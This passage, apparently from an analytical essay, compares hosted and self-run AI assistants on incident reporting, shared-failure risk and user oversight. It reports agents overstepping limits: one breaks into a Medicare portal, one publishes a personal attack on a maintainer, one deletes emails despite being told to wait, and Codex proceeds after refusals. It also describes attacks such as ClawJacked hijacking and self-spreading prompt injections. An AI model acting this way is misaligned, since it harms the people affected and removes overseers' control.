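The response to the Medicare breach was slower. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a portal at another, Services Australia. It retrieved unpublished data, read some of the portal's program files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

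OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. The company found it only because it was reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The government hadn't noticed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI then waited another 29 days before telling Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia could have started closing the security hole in August if it had been given just the name of the portal.

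The email finally went to a public address for reporting security flaws, which Services Australia checked once a day. Staff read it almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. A prompt report can still be slow to take effect if it goes to the wrong place. OpenAI was better placed than most to find the right one, because it had a team of investigators and a chief executive who met ministers.

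Still, without central records the breach might never have been discovered. Because OpenAI had kept the runs from June, it could search them in August for behaviour it hadn't known to look for earlier. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and had found no similar cases on Australian sites. Nobody could run that search across self-run assistants, because their records are on thousands of separate machines.

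OpenAI also appears to have become faster. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the same committee that it now monitors models in real time during tests. He said this let it warn the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another improper access.

### An agent nobody could name

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain the charting library matplotlib. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from the OpenClaw agent MJ Rathbun, which then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally. He read it and began drafting a public reply the same day. Shambaugh already had some idea of what OpenClaw agents could do, and he doubts that the next thousand people will be as well prepared.

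Tracing the agent to a person was much harder. Shambaugh appealed for help and used the agent's public GitHub activity to work out when it had been running. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), copied in the AI Incident Database, describes 59 hours of continuous activity from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning, with the attack published eight hours in. A person would have slept in that time, so this is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it didn't reveal who had set the software up.

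The operator came forward voluntarily and anonymously six days after the attack, and Shambaugh has declined to publish the clues he found to their identity. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he writes that the operator never explained why they had left the agent running for those six days, during which it kept trying to submit code to other projects. Its GitHub account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but an operator with the same files could restart it under another name.

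The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer) with its own accounts, so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. This didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish anything. The operator also switched between several models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator didn't name any of them, so Shambaugh had no provider to complain to.

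MJ Rathbun's persona file, SOUL.md, called the agent a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, push back against humans or AI that tried to bully it, and champion free speech. The file allowed everything except being an asshole and leaking private information. Shambaugh thinks the file is most remarkable for being so ordinary. It contained no trick to get past the model's safeguards, and an auditor who read it would probably have expected a rude coding assistant.

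It isn't clear who wrote all of the agent's configuration file. The file included an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator said they didn't know when two of the most combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh asked for the file's history, which might have settled the matter. The public knows the configuration only from the operator's copy and one the agent published, which lacked the last few lines. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretending to be an AI wrote it. By contrast, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assess how its agents had behaved.

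The operator said they supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words, and told it to act more professionally when it reported that people were angry about the post. The agent apologised publicly but left the attack online.

GitHub was the only outside party that clearly could have stopped the agent's activity on its platform. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account because that would also have deleted the public record of what happened. Suspending an account while keeping its contents would stop the activity and preserve the record, and a service that expects agents among its users should be able to do that quickly.

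The news site Ars Technica handled a second error in the same affair very differently. Its article about the story attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI had made up. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh points out that Ars Technica's readers knew whom to blame and could press for a correction, while MJ Rathbun's operator had no reputation to lose.

### Flaws in the harness itself

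The fault in MJ Rathbun's case was in one installation or in whoever ran it, whereas a flaw in OpenClaw's code affects everyone who runs the same version.

The best-known example is ClawJacked, which *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) classifies as cross-site WebSocket hijacking. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so two programs can keep exchanging messages, and OpenClaw's gateway accepts commands over one. In this type of attack, the owner visits a malicious web page, and code on the page uses her browser to connect to the gateway as if it were her. The attacker can then give the assistant orders without planting anything in her mail.

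OpenClaw's developers reportedly fixed ClawJacked within 24 hours, faster than OpenAI responded to GPT-4o's flattery. But the fix was a new version of the software, so it protected only the owners who installed it.

Owners had many fixes to install because OpenClaw has a long list of recorded vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues report that one tracker added nine entries in four days in March. As with Firefox, each fix can also guide attackers until owners install it.

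Some owners use derivatives of OpenClaw, which other people have built by modifying or redesigning it. Li and colleagues classified more than 50 of them. If a derivative shares the flawed code, its users have to wait for its maintainers to adopt the fix before they can install it. A small project whose maintainer has lost interest may never adopt it.

Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said AI had cut the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This is a politician's round figure for software in general, but even if the true time is several times longer, many owners will still be running the old version when the first attacks begin.

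### The arithmetic of repair

Suppose a flaw affects one million assistants, and count each day that one assistant remains exposed as one assistant-day.

If a provider hosts all 1,000,000 assistants and removes the flaw for everyone after 4 days, roughly as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the exposure is 4 million assistant-days.

Now suppose that their owners run them, that the maintainers publish a fix after only 1 day, and that half of the remaining owners install it every 10 days:

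- Before the fix, all of the assistants are exposed for one day, which makes 1 million assistant-days.
- After a further t days, 1,000,000 × (1/2)^(t/10) assistants are still exposed. Half of them are left after 10 days, and an eighth after 30.
- Adding up everything after the fix gives 1,000,000 × 10 / ln 2, or about 14.4 million assistant-days.
- The total is about 15.4 million.

The maintainers were three days quicker than the provider, but the exposure in their case is nearly four times as large. On these figures, the provider loses its advantage if it takes more than about 15 days to notice the flaw and act.

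Providers can take that long. OpenAI needed 55 days to find the Medicare breach, and a flaw that stayed in a million hosted assistants for 55 days would cause 55 million assistant-days of exposure. The comparison assumes, though, that the maintainers notice their flaw within a day. If both sides take equally long to notice a flaw and prepare a fix, the hosted assistants always have 14.4 million fewer assistant-days of exposure. Self-run assistants have less exposure only if somebody finds their flaws about two weeks sooner than the provider would find the same flaws in its own system. Open code gives outsiders a chance to find flaws that early, but doesn't ensure that anyone looks.

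The result also depends heavily on how quickly owners update:

| What happens | Exposure in assistant-days |
|---|---|
| Provider withdraws the flaw after 4 days | 4 million |
| Fix after 1 day; half the remaining owners update every 2 days | 3.9 million |
| Fix after 1 day; half the remaining owners update every 10 days | 15.4 million |
| The same, but one owner in ten never updates (first 90 days after the fix) | 23 million |
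| Provider withdraws the flaw after 55 days | 55 million |

The ten-day figure is an assumption. Repeated scans of exposed gateways could show how quickly their owners update, though they are probably slower than average. OpenClaw's maintainers could get a better figure by counting how many owners run each version, using data from those who agree to share it.

A harness that updated itself would remove most of the difference. Its maintainers would then have much the same power over a million computers as a provider has over its servers, including the power to distribute a bad version. An owner who approves each update keeps more control but stays exposed for longer.

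When the new version is the faulty one, as with GPT-4o, slow updating means that fewer people get the fault, but it may not reduce total exposure. If half the remaining owners update every 10 days and the maintainers withdraw a bad version after 4 days, only about 24% will have installed it. But if those owners are just as slow to replace it, each keeps the fault for longer, and their exposure adds up to 4 million assistant-days, the same as when a provider gives the bad version to everyone and withdraws it after 4 days.

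Assistant-days are only a rough measure of harm, because an attacker who can take over every exposed gateway in one night does most of the damage before providers or owners have acted. The best immediate response is to shut down the affected systems. A provider can do that for all its users, but the owner of a self-run assistant first has to hear about the attack. If her assistant uses a provider's model, the provider could help by refusing calls from harness versions with a known flaw, as long as the harness reports its version accurately.

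### Who has to report an incident

OpenAI's long silence over Medicare was apparently legal. Companies in Australia can decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The European Union and some American states have created duties to report, but mainly for the developers of large models.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who has to report | Time allowed |
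|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Developers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Mainly the companies that supply the systems | Usually up to 15 days |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
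| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |
| Australia's planned law | Government proposal | AI companies | Not yet set |

The EU AI Act calls an operator a "deployer" and exempts individuals from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The owner of the mail assistant therefore has no duty under the Act to tell anybody that it sent a bank statement to an impostor. A plumber who used the same assistant for his business wouldn't be exempt, but he probably wouldn't have to report the incident either, because deployers must report serious incidents only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

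Altering a model can make someone a provider under the Act, with duties of their own. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^24 calculations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^23, and a home graphics card performing 10^14 useful calculations a second would need more than a century to reach it. The guideline spares hobbyists from rules written for large companies, but computing power is a poor guide to how dangerous an alteration is, since removing the same model's refusals can take minutes.

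The developer of the original model may still have a duty to report the harm. Under the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This could cover harm done by an OpenClaw agent running on such a model. But a developer can report only what it learns about, and if the owner had downloaded the weights, the developer would have to hear about the harm from her, the victim or the press.

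California's law has a narrower definition of what developers must report, covering mainly death, injury and the risk of catastrophe, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Copying unpublished health statistics would probably not qualify, and an attack on a volunteer's reputation almost certainly wouldn't. Neither California's law nor New York's requires the private owner of an assistant to report anything.

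Australia's government wants to close the gap that the Medicare case exposed. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. According to Head Topics, the plan would require AI companies to report breaches and other harms within a fixed period. A new regulator could impose significant penalties, with some protection for companies that reported in time. Computertrends adds that the rules would make evaluation of open models compulsory. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report.

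A rule like this could have shortened OpenAI's 29-day wait, but not the 55 days before that, when the company hadn't yet found the incident. A short deadline that runs from discovery could discourage a company from looking through old records, so the protection for prompt reports matters.

Extending the reporting duty to every owner would be hard to justify. Millions of people would have to decide whether a misdirected email counted as an incident, and those who most needed to report would be the hardest to find. The duty would be more practical for organisations that see harm from many assistants, such as banks, large online services and registries. GitHub, for example, could have told a regulator about MJ Rathbun without knowing who ran it.

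Owners can already report incidents voluntarily, and the AI Incident Database accepts public submissions. MJ Rathbun's operator could have explained within hours what the agent was and how they had set it up, but they had little reason to. Leniency for prompt reports would have given them a reason only if they had expected to be identified anyway.

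## Whether variety limits how far one failure spreads

The robustness argument for user control is that the time it takes to repair a flaw matters less if few assistants have it. The strength of this argument depends on how much the assistants actually differ.

### The monoculture argument

A farmer who plants one variety of potato can lose the whole crop to a single blight. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six other security specialists, including Schneier, applied this reasoning to computers. Most desktop machines then ran Microsoft Windows, so an attacker who found one flaw could use it on most of them. Earlier that year, two worms, Slammer and Blaster, had copied themselves over the internet between machines running Microsoft software.

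A common objection is that uniform systems are also easier to defend. An organisation with five operating systems has five sets of flaws to fix, and an attacker who needs only one way in has more to choose from. The monoculture argument therefore mainly concerns how much one failure can destroy at once, and doesn't show that a varied system will fail less often.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan extended the idea to algorithms in 2021. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) summarises their result as showing that people can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is better than each of the alternatives. Suppose several employers rank the same job applicants. If each uses its own imperfect method, an applicant whom one employer underrates may do well with another. If they all use the same ranking, even the most accurate one, they all underrate the same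 applicants.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Rishi Bommasani and co-authors, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. With mail assistants, for example, one popular model might mistake a plumber's invoices for fraud. He would go unpaid if all his customers used that model, but at least some would probably pay him if they used several different ones.

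### The mathematics of shared failure

Suppose equal numbers of assistants run on each of k models. Each month, each model has a probability p of a failure that affects every assistant running on it. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two models, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

The expected share of assistants that fail in a month is p, however many models there are. What changes is the variance, which measures how far the share swings around that average:

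variance = p(1 − p) × [(1 − r)/k + r]

Each of the k models contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of r × p(1 − p). Dividing the sum by k² gives the formula.

Suppose p, the chance that a model fails in a given month, is 1%. If everyone uses one model, all the assistants fail together in one month out of 100, on average. With ten independent models, at least one fails in 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of months, but the failure usually affects only a tenth of the assistants. The probability that all ten fail in the same month is 0.01^10, or 10^-20.

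Correlation removes much of this benefit. The table shows how much several models reduce the variance compared with one shared model.

| Correlation between models | 2 models | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 72% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 45% | 49.5% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 9% | 9.9% |

When r is 0.5, if one model fails, each other model has about a 50% chance of failing in the same month. Using ten models then cuts the variance by only 45%, and no number of models can cut it by more than half. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) compares this to investing. Someone who buys shares in many companies is protected if one goes bankrupt, but not if there is a recession. The work also uses invented numbers, so it explains the structure of the problem without estimating its size.

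The formula also assumes the models are equally popular. If they aren't, the sum of the squares of their shares replaces 1/k. If one model has 60% of the assistants and nine others split the rest equally, the sum is about 0.38, so these ten models give about as much protection as two or three equally popular ones.

Variety can also raise p. If people switch from one well-tested model that fails in 1% of months to ten independent models that each fail in 3%, very large failures become much rarer, but three times as many assistants fail on average. Someone who fears a catastrophe might accept that, but someone who mostly wants her mail assistant to work probably would not.

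With more variety, incident responders face smaller but more frequent failures. If p is 1% and a million assistants all use one model, responders can expect one failure in 100 months, affecting all million. If the assistants are split evenly among ten independent models, responders can expect about ten failures in that time, each affecting 100,000. A bank's fraud team might cope with 100,000 forged payments but not with a million at once. However, someone has to trace and repair ten faults, and some of the ten developers may be slow or hard to reach. Small failures are also easier to overlook.

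### How often different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so we shouldn't expect their failures to be independent. Kim and co-authors tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) on large collections of models, one of which had 349. For questions that two models had both answered wrongly, the researchers measured how often the models had picked the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

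When two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same answer, and some pairs almost always did. Two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so for 99.87%, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An operator who switched between the Google and Writer models for variety would have gained very little, and could not have known that from their names.

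More accurate models also had more similar errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* cites one possible explanation, that larger models converge on the same internal picture of the world. If so, progress would reduce p but raise r, making failures rarer while causing more of them to hit several models at once.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found similar agreement among 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

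On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, and all 15 were wrong on the remaining 1.6%. If 15 models were each wrong 30% of the time and their errors were independent, they would all miss the same question about once in 70 million questions. Part of the difference arises because some questions are harder for every model. Different assistants can fail together for the same reason, since a convincing forged invoice is harder for all of them to detect than a clumsy one.

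These results mean that asking several models and following the majority, as a careful owner might before a large payment, gives less protection than it seems to. Gwern's guardian angels, which ask their owner when slightly different copies disagree, would not ask if the copies all made the same mistake. Variety helps the plumber more, because he needs only some of his customers' assistants to judge him correctly. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) describes the hope that using more models leaves people some recourse, even if the models' errors are partly correlated. But in its experiments, language models made much more similar choices than people did when nothing rewarded agreement. Replacing a thousand people with a thousand assistants could therefore reduce variety even if the assistants ran on many models.

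None of these studies measured r as the formula defines it. They show which wrong answers models choose on tests, but an assistant can fail in many other ways. There is no obvious reason why a server outage or a bad update at one provider would affect another provider's model, so r is probably low for those failures and higher for mistakes of judgement.

### When a failure can spread

In the cases discussed so far, each model fails on its own. A prompt injection can also pass from one assistant to another if the first copies the malicious text into something the second reads.

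Suppose an infected assistant would infect four others if all were susceptible. If only a share s are susceptible, it infects 4s on average. An outbreak dies out when that number is below one, so when s is below a quarter. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same threshold in terms of contacts. If each contact has a probability p of passing the text on, the text tends to spread when agents meet more than 1/p others.

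Four is a plausible number for a bad case. *AgentWorm* (2026) calculated 4.2 new infections per infected agent for the most compliant model it tested, assuming each agent had five contacts and all agents were alike. Even above the threshold, an outbreak can die out by chance. If each infected assistant has four contacts, and each contact has a one-in-three chance of catching the infection, an outbreak that begins with one assistant dies out about 43% of the time.

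Using different models helps to the extent that an attack on one fails on the others. If assistants are split evenly among ten models and mix at random, and an attack always works on one model and works on each of the other nine with probability t, the average susceptibility is (1 − t)/10 + t. This has the same form as the variance formula. The average falls below a quarter, the level at which the outbreak starts to shrink, only if t is less than one in six. At t = 0.5, each infected assistant would infect 2.2 others, so the outbreak would grow.

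However, assistants don't interact at random. Colleagues exchange far more documents with each other than with strangers, and their employer may have given them all the same assistant. An attack could then spread through the whole office even if the rest of the country used other models. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, account for this with a table that has one number for each pair of model families. Each number combines how often agents of the first family pass material to the second, how likely the second is to act on it, and how long the first stays infected. Whether an outbreak can grow depends on the whole table, so a population can include many models and still contain one group in which the infection sustains itself.

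The number of contacts each agent has can matter more than the number of different models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that making an attack ten times less likely to succeed doesn't help if each message then reaches ten times as many agents. On a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model in the paper's comparison would pass the threshold with more than ten agents.

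### Simulated outbreaks

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated people whose OpenClaw assistants read and wrote documents for them. The assistants had private memories and couldn't message each other, so an infection could spread only through documents their users exchanged. In each simulation, all the assistants ran on the same model. Groups of 3 to 12 assistants began with one infected document, and groups of 30 began with three.

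| Model that every assistant used | Average share infected, small groups | Share infected, large groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 60–80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 77–97% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 90–100% |

In the large groups, assistants infected early on each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others. At the higher rate, an outbreak dies out if fewer than 48% of assistants are susceptible. If three models were equally popular and the attack worked on only one of them, a third of assistants would be susceptible, and the outbreak would die out as long as the assistants mixed at random.

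The simulations can't show how often that condition holds, because the researchers developed a separate attack for each model. The attack on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development runs. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, and they warn against treating this as evidence that the model is immune. If each model does need a separately developed attack, variety makes a large outbreak more expensive to start, even where it wouldn't prevent one.

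In the large groups, the most infectious 20% of infected assistants caused 69% of the transmissions, while 53% infected nobody. One document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps of the simulation. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended such an outbreak, because the next infected document could reinfect it. Checking widely shared documents would probably help more than persuading everyone to use a different model.

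Papadopoulos and colleagues provide some evidence on whether an attack developed against one model works on others. They developed self-spreading messages that got agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to take an unwanted action. The messages usually worked on Google's Gemini 3 Flash too, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also made by Anthropic, was immune. An owner who switched from Haiku to GPT-5.4 would have changed providers without becoming any safer from these messages, but switching to Sonnet would have protected them.

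An agent may also continue harmful work it would not have started itself. Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks in which a prohibited action was possible. On ordinary versions of the tasks, the agents took that action 0% to 5% of the time, depending on the model. When their history showed an earlier agent about to take it, they did so 40% to 95% of the time. The researchers tested only this one step, using histories they produced with a modified model, and they don't claim to have shown an outbreak.

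Nobody appears to have released the same attack in a uniform population and in a mixed one of the same size, which would be the most useful comparison. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect ideas to spread less well among more varied agents, partly because each agent rewords what it passes on, but they didn't test this.

There is little sign of large outbreaks outside simulations so far. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts on Moltbook, the social network for agents, but none spread very successfully. When they built their own copy of the site, their method of developing messages stopped working, partly because agents trusted posts less than direct messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that OpenAI has seen prompt injections that copied themselves during the training of its models, with no effects outside the simulated tools.

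### What owners really vary

An OpenClaw owner can give her assistant its own name, personality and opinions, but this kind of variety seems to offer little protection. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave agents one of five personalities, including a zen master and a pirate, and found that the personalities didn't protect them from the self-spreading messages. The pirate followed a message's instructions to install unknown software and reported back in character.

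Other parts of the instructions did matter. Agents with an empty persona file were more likely to be infected. Agents with a coding task were less likely to spread the message, mainly because the work distracted them from passing it on. A paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas made agents immune in these tests, and in many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the message from its file.

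The warning works because of its content, so it would protect people best if every assistant had it. In this case, uniform instructions are safer than varied ones.

| What owners vary | Failures that this can contain | Failures that can still reach everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Bad advice or odd behaviour caused by one persona file | Faults in a shared model, harness or skill |
| Model | A bad model update; attacks that work on only one model | A flaw in the harness; a malicious skill |
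| Harness | A flaw in one harness, such as ClawJacked | A fault in a popular model or in a protocol that every harness uses |
| Skills | A malicious or broken skill | A fault in the model or the harness |

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen among the models that OpenClaw can use. Owners therefore have a real choice of model, but they all use OpenClaw's harness, and most get their skills from the same registry. OpenClaw's many derivatives may have inherited the same code, in which case they add less variety than their number suggests.

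Models with different names may also have a common origin. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of shared blind spots among agents that have the same base model, training heritage or prompt. Someone who downloads two modified models for variety may find that both were made from the same version of Llama.

SentinelLABS's scan of exposed Ollama servers provides the best evidence on which models people choose to run. Llama was the most common family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether the researchers counted servers, observations or days online. Llama and Qwen2 appeared together on 40,694 servers, about half of those with more than one family.

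The servers also stored their models in similar ways. To fit a model on cheaper hardware, people compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits. One 4-bit format was on 48% of the servers, and 4-bit formats made up 72% of all formats observed. SentinelLABS calls this a "brittle monoculture" because a flaw in how compressed models handle certain text could affect much of the network at once.

That is a reasonable warning, but nobody has yet shown such a flaw. The scan also searched only for Ollama, so every server it found used the same program, and we can't use it to estimate how common other programs are. It does show that thousands of people who make their own decisions can still end up with much the same system. They have similar hardware and read the same recommendations, and only a few laboratories publish models good enough to be worth running.

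Hosted assistants have some variety too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers how insurers might cover AI agents, notes that large providers keep several model families that fail in different ways. If one family failed, a provider could move its customers to another. But the paper also lists dangers that would affect both hosted and self-run assistants, such as poisoned training data, attacks that work on every model, and a flaw in MCP, the protocol that most agents use to reach their tools. An owner can't avoid these by changing her model.

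### One change to everyone's instructions

A provider's standing instructions are another shared component, and faulty ones can do a lot of damage. On 14 May 2025, the account of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said that someone had changed the account's instructions without authorisation, and promised to publish Grok's instructions and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

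Less than two months later, the same account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change to the software around the model, not the model itself, and said the change had brought back old instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, and they remained active for 16 hours.

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o came from a new version of the model, but both of Grok's failures came from a few lines of instructions. Anyone who prompted the account during those hours got the altered Grok, whether or not they wanted the change. OpenClaw's maintainers could make a similar mistake in the harness's default files. The mistake would affect new installations and anyone who accepted the new defaults, but owners who had written their own files could keep them.

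Central control let xAI repair Grok quickly by removing the text for everyone. xAI could also have prevented most of the harm by having users on different versions at first. If a provider gives each change to 1% of its users first, a bad change reaches few people before somebody can stop it. A provider could test a warning against self-spreading messages the same way before giving it to every assistant. But a small trial helps only if someone recognises the fault, and the users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering GPT-4o.

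## Whether users can oversee their own assistants

Many supporters of user control claim that the people who configure their own assistants are best placed to notice and correct errors. These users know what they asked for, know their own circumstances, such as whether they have an accountant, and can change their settings quickly. But this helps only if they check what the assistant does, can stop it in time, and can make their corrections last.

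### How closely people watch

Some of the best evidence on whether users can oversee their own assistants comes from people who work in software. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them between June and August and used the answers to design a survey, which 115 people completed. All of them used agents, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, that ask permission before taking certain actions. The 107 who had noticed such requests, or thought they might have, answered questions about how they oversee their agents and could choose more than one answer.

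| Way of overseeing an agent | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop it while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |

The 40.2% may include people who leave an agent alone only for routine work. One interviewee did so for software tests confined to a single folder. Another said they just hoped the agent would do the right thing.

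Among respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher because the answers were self-reported. Time pressure matters too. An interviewee who had three hours to deliver some code said they read none of it, checked that it worked and shipped it.

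The sample came from the researchers' contacts, social media and online forums, so it may contain too many people with strong opinions about permissions. These people also understand software better than most owners of a mail assistant do, and they can often restore damaged code from a backup. Of the 107, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, whereas owners of a mail assistant have already given it access to their email.

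### Approval fatigue

People who approve dozens of similar requests tend to stop thinking about each one, a pattern researchers call approval fatigue. Similarly, people notice security warnings less the more often they see them. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A careful user might refuse all 10, along with 60 harmless ones because she would rather do the work another way. A tired user might refuse 70 at random, which on average would stop fewer than one of the harmful ones. Both users approve 93% of requests, so to tell them apart, Anthropic would have to know how many of the harmful requests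 each approves.

An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues also describe, comes closer to measuring that. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of those in which the agent overstepped.

Anthropic has since added Auto Mode, a way to skip permission prompts, partly to reduce approval fatigue. Fewer prompts could mean better oversight. Suppose the tired user stops one of the 10 harmful actions when she has to judge all 1,000. Now suppose the harness shows her only the 50 actions it rates riskiest, and these include eight of the harmful ones. If she catches three-quarters of those eight, she stops six.

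The improvement depends on which 50 she sees. If the harness uses fixed rules, such as always asking before it deletes, sends or pays, she can read the rules and change them. If a model decides what to show her, she has to trust its judgement. Salerno and colleagues cite a comparison of five commercial agents in which users often had to choose between tiring manual approval and letting a model decide, with limited transparency.

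A harness that learns from a user's past choices could weaken oversight further. If she repeatedly approved an action while tired, the harness would treat those approvals as evidence that she wants the agent to do it again.

### Whether people replace watching with limits

People who stop approving every step may still oversee their agents by setting limits beforehand. About half the respondents in the survey set limits, and 40.2% did little monitoring. If everyone who did little monitoring had also set limits, most of them would have good reason to monitor so little. The published percentages don't show how many did both. They correspond to about 54 people who set limits and 43 who did little monitoring, so anywhere from none to all of those 43 could have set limits.

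Yan's experiment is less encouraging. The rules that some participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. One likely reason is that participants chose "ask" for most of their rules, which left them to decide later, when they were busy. This is only one simulation, but it suggests that a limit helps most when it applies without the user having to decide.

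Limits also don't specify how much of an agent's access a task requires. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with a new approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, "do nothing that needs my password" is a much stronger limit than "do not open this password file".

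### The deleted emails

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was far better prepared than most owners to oversee an assistant. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, her OpenClaw agent had managed a test inbox well for weeks, and she came to trust it. She then connected it to her real inbox. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

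We know this from Yue's own post of 23 February, which IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces along with part of the agent's apology. The extent of the damage is less certain. Ying and colleagues wrote that the agent deleted her whole inbox, but TechBriefly puts the loss at more than 200 emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page lists the case as an attempted deletion.

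The cause isn't certain either. Ying and colleagues blamed the compression of older text, and Yue suspected the same because her real inbox was so large. But she also said she might have missed an instruction to "be proactive" when she deleted all those she could find in the agent's files, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue noticed the error immediately and understood what was happening, which is good evidence for part of the claim about owners. But she had no way to stop the agent. She had also learned little about how it would handle a large inbox from its weeks of success on a small one. If the agent had had permission to read mail but not delete it, compression couldn't have removed that limit.

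### The gym booking

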